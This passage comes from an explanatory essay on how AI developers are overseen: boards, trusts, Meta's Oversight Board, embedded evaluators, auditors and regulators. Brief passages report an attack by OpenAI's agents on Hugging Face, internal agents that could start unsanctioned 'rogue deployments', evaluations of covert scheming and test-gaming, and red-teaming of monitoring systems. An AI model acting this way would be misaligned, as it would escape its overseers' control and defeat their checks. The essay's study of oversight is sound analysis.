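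Replacing directors works better against a pattern of bad decisions than against a single one. This matches Anthropic's 2023 statement that it expected the trust to concern itself with long-range issues and leave ordinary commercial strategy alone. That division is sensible if dangerous decisions take months to develop. If the danger comes from one release, or from using a model inside the company before any release, the trust may find out too late.

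### How OpenAI's board lost in 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. Four years later it moved its commercial work into a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The nonprofit's board remained in charge. The directors' duty was to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and investors could not vote them out.

By November 2023 the board had only six members, because three had left that year and the remaining members had not agreed on replacements. Three of the six worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy.

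On 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. In a public statement, they accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its main supplier of computing power, had almost no warning. Within three days it offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow them.

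More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the board resigned. Late on 21 November the company announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, while D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

Toner explained the decision in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the directors had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In sworn testimony in 2025, Sutskever said he had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct. He said he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the board was not obviously friendly with him.

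OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct had not made his removal necessary. It also found that the board had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety. The summary is useful, but OpenAI is an interested party that hired the firm itself and never published the full report.

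Fortune (2026) compares OpenAI's old structure with the Ben & Jerry's board. It quotes Jesse Fried's objection that the Ben & Jerry's board members could do any amount of damage to Unilever and "couldn't easily be removed". The second part of that objection did not hold for OpenAI, where three directors were gone in five days even though nobody had the legal right to remove them.

The board had the legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, but could not use it without staff to run the company and a supplier of computing power. Before Microsoft's offer, a director who cared about safety might have accepted the company's collapse to protect the mission. The employees' letter claimed that the board had told managers that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". After the offer, if the board refused to give in, the same people would probably build the same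 systems at Microsoft, with no mission-bound board above them, so even a director willing to sacrifice the company for safety had a good reason to yield.

Employees had their own reasons to want Altman back. The crisis threatened a planned deal that would let them sell shares at a price valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion. Many also liked Altman, and the board had given them no evidence against him. The board might have kept more of them on its side by publishing specific reasons on the first day, although lawyers tend to advise against this.

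The directors acted against a powerful chief executive even though doing so hurt them personally. Screening for values is supposed to select people who will do this, so the episode does not prove that such screening fails. The directors were also inexperienced and poorly prepared, and their only options were to dismiss Altman or put up with him. Toner and McCauley later wrote in *The Economist* that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and called for government regulation.

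### OpenAI's smaller and more usable power

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. Four months later, the company made the committee independent of management. Altman left, and Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair.

The restructuring of October 2025 gave the committee firmer backing. OpenAI's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took a stake of about 26 per cent and the sole right to appoint the company's directors, whom it can also remove. Microsoft held about 27 per cent. As well as the committee's right to halt a release, Delaware's attorney general secured several promises about who would oversee whom:

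- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but may attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the chair of the committee, had to be people who did not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

These terms address some of the problems of 2023. Delaying one model is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive. It doesn't threaten anyone's job, so it is less likely to start a revolt, and the committee can do it again the following month. The committee has requested two delays and met no opposition, which is consistent with this, though how much was at stake is unknown. The attorney general's authority, unlike the old board's, also doesn't depend on whether OpenAI's staff stay.

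The overlap between the two boards is the main weakness. When the restructuring closed, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. The nonprofit appointed Christiano in September 2026, a month before the deadline for having at least two such directors. Even so, if a nonprofit has eight directors and six of them also sit on the company's board, those six can reappoint themselves over the objections of the other two. They could also replace a committee they disliked, although they would have to explain any significant change to the attorney general.

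It is hard to predict how staff would react if the committee blocked a major model. Nearly all of them backed the chief executive in 2023, but they had doubts about the strongest models in late 2026, so they might support a committee that stopped one. Publishing its reasons would also help the committee win their support.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta designed its Oversight Board as something like a court of appeal for Facebook and Instagram. Its members include former judges, journalists, legal scholars and a former prime minister of Denmark. Meta picked the first four co-chairs and worked with them to choose other members, but then handed formal appointments to a separate trust. Members serve three-year terms, during which the trustees can remove them for breaking the code of conduct but not for how they vote on a case.

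A panel of five usually considers a case, and a majority of the full board must approve the decision. The board publishes its reasons, including any minority view. Meta must restore or remove the post within seven days, unless this would break the law, and respond publicly to any wider recommendations within 60 days. By late 2026 the board had issued more than 200 binding decisions. By the board's count, Meta has at least partly adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations.

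The trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot take back its contributions. Meta began with $130 million in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. A trust agreement dated December 2025 and published by the Oversight Board (2026) gives the trustees power to form companies, deal with legal claims and hire help. The promise to oby the board is weaker than the financial arrangements. In an amendment released by the Oversight Board (2023), companies that fund the trust commit that they "intend to follow" the board's decisions on individual content, which leaves them some room to change their minds.

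Meta has generally carried out the Oversight Board's binding rulings. In June 2023 the board ordered it to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his political opponents with violence. Meta took the video down but refused the board's recommendation to suspend his accounts for six months. The board could bind Meta on a single post but not on the much more important question of whether a head of government could keep using the platform.

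The adoption figure is also weaker evidence of the board's influence than it seems, because it may include recommendations that Meta would have carried out anyway. If the board made 100 recommendations and Meta would have carried out 60 of them regardless, adopting those 60 and 15 others would give an adoption rate of 75 per cent, but the board would have changed only 15 decisions. The real number Meta would have carried out anyway is unknown. A board can also raise its adoption rate by recommending things it expects the company to accept.

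In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech without consulting its Oversight Board. The board at first publicly welcomed the news about fact-checking, but by April it was criticising Meta for having "announced hastily, in a departure from regular procedure" changes that affected users around the world. Meta had not broken any promise, because it had agreed only to obey rulings on individual posts and to answer recommendations, and had kept the right to write its own rules.

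A similar body at an AI company could rule on whether a model should have refused a particular request, and build up a useful record of its reasons. But its rulings would do little for safety if it had no say over whether the company trained a more dangerous model.

Funding may also become a problem, because Meta has assured it only through 2028. A member appointed in late 2026 could still have almost a year left to serve when it runs out. Fixed terms protect members from dismissal over a single ruling, but they offer less protection if the whole board has to ask Meta for its next budget. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation faced the same problem, with much less notice than Meta has given the board.

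### Where each body has control

The three bodies have their strongest powers at different stages.

| Stage | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's nonprofit and its committee | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing members | Trustees choose their successors after notifying a committee of the company's board | Nonprofit directors choose their successors | A separate trust makes the formal appointments |
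| Choosing the company's leaders | Elects four of seven directors | Appoints and can remove every director | No role |
| Individual decisions | Advises, and acts through its directors | Can halt a release | Binding on single posts |
| Giving reasons | Publishes no rulings | Has not explained its two requests for delay | Publishes reasons for its decisions |
| Who could weaken it | Founders and employees together | The nonprofit's board, most of which overlaps with the company's | Meta, by writing new rules or ending its funding |

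No single body has the best entry in every row. Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's nonprofit have far more power than Meta's board, but outsiders see much less of how they use it. Meta's board can be open partly because little depends on any one of its rulings. An AI company could publish that its overseers had met, how they voted and roughly why, though it could not publish every detail of a decision about a dangerous model.

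Only Meta's board has made enough decisions for outsiders to judge it. OpenAI's board has had one major public defeat and two delays that drew little attention. Anthropic's trust has not yet overruled management in any publicly known case. That could mean that the trustees and management have agreed on everything important, that the trustees have won arguments in private, or that the trustees have avoided arguments they expected to lose.

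Three years without a visible conflict with management is only weak evidence of whether the trust is strong or weak. Suppose, for illustration, that a strong trust had a 20 per cent chance of such a conflict in that time and a weak one had a 5 per cent chance. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now put the chance that the trust is strong at about 46 per cent. The estimate will hardly move unless a strong trust would have been much more likely to fight in public.

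The trust's appointments are easier to learn from because it has to make them publicly. So far it has chosen experienced executives whom the founders could comfortably work with. Appointing a well-qualified critic whom management had opposed would be better evidence of its independence than several more years without a dispute.

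## Outside evaluators and public regulators of AI

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's directors rely largely on their companies' own staff to explain what a new model can do. Outside evaluators can give them and the public a second opinion. How far to trust that opinion depends on who chose the evaluators, who pays them, who can dismiss them and who controls what they publish.

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argued that such tests could not have caught the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. Evaluators embedded in the company can examine both the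 earlier stages of development and these procedures directly.

### Evaluators at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment, workspace and access to its internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto what they publish. It can, however, require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

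Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older, less favorable agreement that let Anthropic block the review altogether. Anthropic redacted nothing from it, but removed most of the key evidence from METR's November assessment, which was written under the better terms. This is probably because the earlier reviewers had read only Anthropic's own risk report, while the later team had seen information that rival developers would want.

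METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that another expert might have read differently. Greater access makes evaluators better informed, but if they can't publish what they see, the public depends more on their character.

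Anthropic's other main evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. It said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, but neither exists yet.

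Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A customer has some interest in learning that a product is unsafe, but Accenture would risk its fees and a close business relationship by publishing a damaging report. The same arrangement led auditors in Gujarat to invent readings, and a central fund was part of the remedy. AI companies could pay into such a fund without waiting for a government to set one up.

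### Evaluators at OpenAI

Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations and described a narrower scheme.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
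| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for rewards | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four outside evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators may ask to speak to other employees,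 and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

The rule on unapproved conversations could deter the people whom evaluators most need to hear from. Suppose an engineer wants to tell Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Before Apollo heard the details, OpenAI would learn that the engineer had approached the evaluators. Apollo could publish the claim only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found independent proof, such as a log. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose this and explain how the refusal limited its findings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms, which protect OpenAI from published gossip but also give it advance notice of complaints.

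Apollo secured two useful protections: OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) called this agreement an essential part of the pilot. Mowshowitz seems right that OpenAI picked four good organisations but did not keep Altman's promise.

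Short engagements also weaken an evaluator, because an organisation that hopes for a second invitation has a reason to be agreeable during the first. A member of Iran's Guardian Council similarly has a reason to please whoever can reappoint him. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's six-week assessment as an initial exercise. OpenAI could reduce this pressure by agreeing now to several years of assessments and requiring reasons for ending them early.

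### A value screen that nobody wrote down

Many of these companies' evaluators worry about AI catastrophe, because much of the field grew out of a small community concerned about the risk. None of the companies requires this concern. But METR, for example, describes its purpose as finding evidence about dangerous AI so that the world can avoid "catastrophic mistakes", which is unlikely to attract applicants who consider the danger imaginary.

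 METR's self-selection resembles that of the "zealots" in Gailmard and Patty's model, who learn a difficult job because they care about the result.

Two tests offer some evidence of the skill this produces. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Another METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with similar results, according to METR's publications list.

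METR is funded by donations. To limit its financial ties, it takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading developers, though it makes extensive use of free access to the companies' models.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is far from independent of Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges also objects that METR has only about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands, and that the free access to models METR receives is worth millions of dollars.

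The essay is weaker on METR's donors. Gyges traces $10 million from a programme at RAND back to Coefficient Giving, a large funder whose main backers have invested in Anthropic, and suggests that everyone understood where the money would go, but admits to having no proof of this. The objection about access is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Anthropic could stop working with METR, whereas a bank cannot turn away a government examiner.

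METR has described how its dependence on AI companies for access affects its work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. The companies could not veto the report, but any of them could have left the project without the public knowing, and a company with alarming results would have had the most reason to leave.

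METR wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, so it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main findings, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Each decision may have been reasonable, but together they show how evaluators who sincerely care about the danger can still soften a report. Choosing evaluators more strictly for their commitment would not help much, because such people also want to keep the access that lets them study the danger.

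Evaluators from one community may also overlook the same things. Suppose two evaluators each miss a particular danger 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 4 per cent of the time. If half of each evaluator's misses come from a shared assumption, both will miss it about 11 per cent of the time. Hiring four organisations therefore gives OpenAI less protection if their staff learned from the same people and read the same papers.

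Shared assumptions matter more when a field has no agreed tests. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "auditing" was premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and a model that scores well on a test may have learned to game it. She proposed publishing the evidence, which would let people outside the community challenge its judgement, but the redactions at Anthropic make that difficult.

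### Auditors under public rules

Governments have started to require or request audits. Under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will hire auditors before they know the standards, and each can look for a firm whose approach it likes.

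Illinois has gone further with SB 315, the first state law in the US to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A developer can't cancel this legal duty as it could a voluntary partnership. But the audit may still be lenient if the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

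American law has rules to keep financial auditors independent of the companies they audit. Since 2002, a committee of independent directors, rather than the company's managers, has had to hire a listed company's auditor. The partner in charge of the audit must hand it over after five years, and a separate public board inspects the auditing firms. If an auditor takes a senior finance job with a client, the auditor's old firm generally cannot audit that client for a year. None of these rules requires judging anyone's values, and lawmakers could adapt all of them to AI.

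Three proposals in Congress would give the federal government a larger role. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in whose judgement they rely on:

- The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a great deal would depend on how officials used their discretion.
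- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, which makes doing nothing the safe choice for a cautious official.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, where managers could not dismiss them.

The last of these comes closest to bank supervision. It would solve the problem of revocable access but not the shortage of experts, since the government would compete with developers for the same people. Government evaluators would also need a waiting period before they could work for a developer, for the same reason that Anthropic's trustees do.

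Licensing is also disputed. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would not have required evaluators to hold a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Licensing lets a public body exclude incompetent or compromised evaluators before a company can hire them, but it also gives whoever writes the requirements control over who can be an evaluator. If the requirements favoured large consulting firms, small nonprofits such as METR might not qualify. If they favoured experience in AI safety, they would write the AI safety community's informal screening into law.

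### Who can dismiss a regulator

A regulator also needs protection from the government that appoints it. For decades American presidents could remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, without accusing her of any of these. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the dismissal take effect while it considered her case, *Trump v. Slaughter*. When it heard arguments that December, most of the justices seemed inclined to side with the president.

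If Congress cannot protect commissioners from dismissal, an AI regulator's members would have to consider how the president would react to each model they blocked. The Supreme Court has treated the Federal Reserve as a special case because of its unusual structure and history, but a new AI agency would struggle to claim the same exception.

The case matters less for the three proposals because each puts its regulator inside the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can already dismiss at will. Even a separate agency with a single head would have little protection, since the court ruled in 2020 that the president may remove such a head without cause. American lawmakers who want an independent AI regulator may have to rely on other checks, such as a duty to publish decisions, a right for outsiders to sue, and state regulators whom the president cannot dismiss.

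The European Union has put more weight on personal independence. Its AI Act provides for a scientific panel of experts to advise on enforcing its rules for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission selects the members, who must be independent of every AI provider, take instructions from no one and publish a declaration of their interests. These requirements are stricter than a ban on holding equity in the one company under review, and they may exclude some of the people who know most about the newest models.

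The EU's scientific panel of independent experts can send the European Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a serious risk. The office then decides what to do, so the decision may not be independent even though the experts are. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has closer ties to the companies than the panel does but sees far more of what happens inside them.

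The United Nations' scientific panel on AI relies more on disclosure. The Secretary-General recommends its 40 members, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. That limit makes it hard for any one country or company to dominate the panel, but many members could still have ties to the AI industry. Disclosing a tie also does not settle whether it should disqualify a member. Such ties are more acceptable on a panel that only summarises evidence than on a body that can block a model.

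### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. His call raises a selection problem, because anyone who follows it changes the makeup of both the company's staff and the pool of the company's potential overseers.

If 300 of a company's 1,000 employees put safety first and half of them resigned, the group's share of the staff would fall from 30 to about 18 per cent. The 150 who left would outnumber METR's staff by more than four to one, so outside oversight could grow considerably even if only some of them became evaluators or regulators. They would also know the company's weak points, and giving up a well-paid job would be fairly good evidence of their commitment.

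However, embedded evaluators depend on the employees they interview, who, Von Arx said, "tell you what you're missing." If the most worried employees have left, evaluators will hear from people who are less likely to have noticed a problem or to think it worth mentioning. The company would also have fewer people willing to support a committee that delayed a model. Former employees' knowledge of the company's systems also goes out of date quickly.

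Leaving an AI company to work for an outside evaluator or regulator does more good if that organization has the money to hire people and a legal right to enter the company. Without that right, a researcher might give up direct knowledge of a dangerous model for a job that depends on the company's permission to see it. The value of leaving also depends on the person's current job. An engineer who mainly makes models more capable gives up little influence over safety by leaving, while someone who runs the monitoring system may be hard to replace.

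Former employees of AI developers also have conflicts of interest. Many still hold shares, which they would have to sell before evaluating their old company, and they may be reviewing the work of friends or of a manager they resent. An evaluation organization could assign them to a different developer for the first few years.

### Choosing overseers by lot

Drawing names at random is a third way to fill a post. It stops a company, a president or the sitting members from choosing an ally, but it does not test anyone's values or constrain them in office. Ancient Athens filled most of its public offices this way, and it also checked each person's eligibility beforehand and examined their conduct afterwards. It elected its generals, whose work required particular skill.

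A lottery among qualified candidates would suit AI oversight better than one among the whole public. Suppose 30 people are qualified for a board of five, and ten of them would quietly favour the company. If the company chose the board, it could fill every seat from those ten. If the board were drawn by lot, members of that group would hold a majority only about 19 per cent of the time. The company could still try to influence who counted as qualified, so someone else would have to draw up the list.

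*How to prevent leadership hubris?* (Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment in which leaders picked by lottery from among the best performers showed less hubris than those who had simply won a competition. This may be because the lottery winners could not attribute their position to merit alone. The experiment was short and the stakes were small, so it is only modest evidence about people who would hold power over a large company for years.

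*The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2012) used chance variation in who turned up for jury service in Florida to study how the racial makeup of jury pools affected verdicts. When the pool was entirely white, juries convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants, but the gap disappeared when the pool included at least one Black person. A small group drawn at random can therefore be badly unbalanced, but the study also suggests that including a few people from outside a group's usual membership can change its decisions. A board of AI safety experts might benefit from one or two members who do not share the experts' assumptions.

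Citizens' assemblies show that members of the public can handle a difficult subject if they have time and help. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 randomly selected citizens heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners about abortion, and 64 per cent of the members who voted favoured allowing it regardless of the reason. The following year 66 per cent of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban. The similar figures suggest that the assembly's views were not far from the country's, though they don't show that either group was right.

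Selecting members by lottery still requires auditing. In 2018 the Irish organisers discovered that a recruiter had found seven replacement members through personal contacts instead of at random, as required. Most people also decline an invitation to spend several weekends on public business, so those who accept may be unusually interested in politics. The organisers can also influence the result through their choice of which experts the members hear.

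Assemblies usually lack power as well. The 150 members of France's citizens' convention on climate produced 149 proposals in 2020. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but the government weakened or dropped many. An AI company that convened a citizens' panel could do the same unless a law or contract required it to respond.

Randomly chosen citizens could not do METR's work, and a company would be reluctant to show them the secrets it redacts even from METR's reports. But they would be better suited to deciding how much delay, or how much risk, the public should accept in return for a more capable model. Expertise in testing models doesn't give anyone special authority on that question, and people who have spent their careers worrying about AI are not a representative group to decide it for everyone else.
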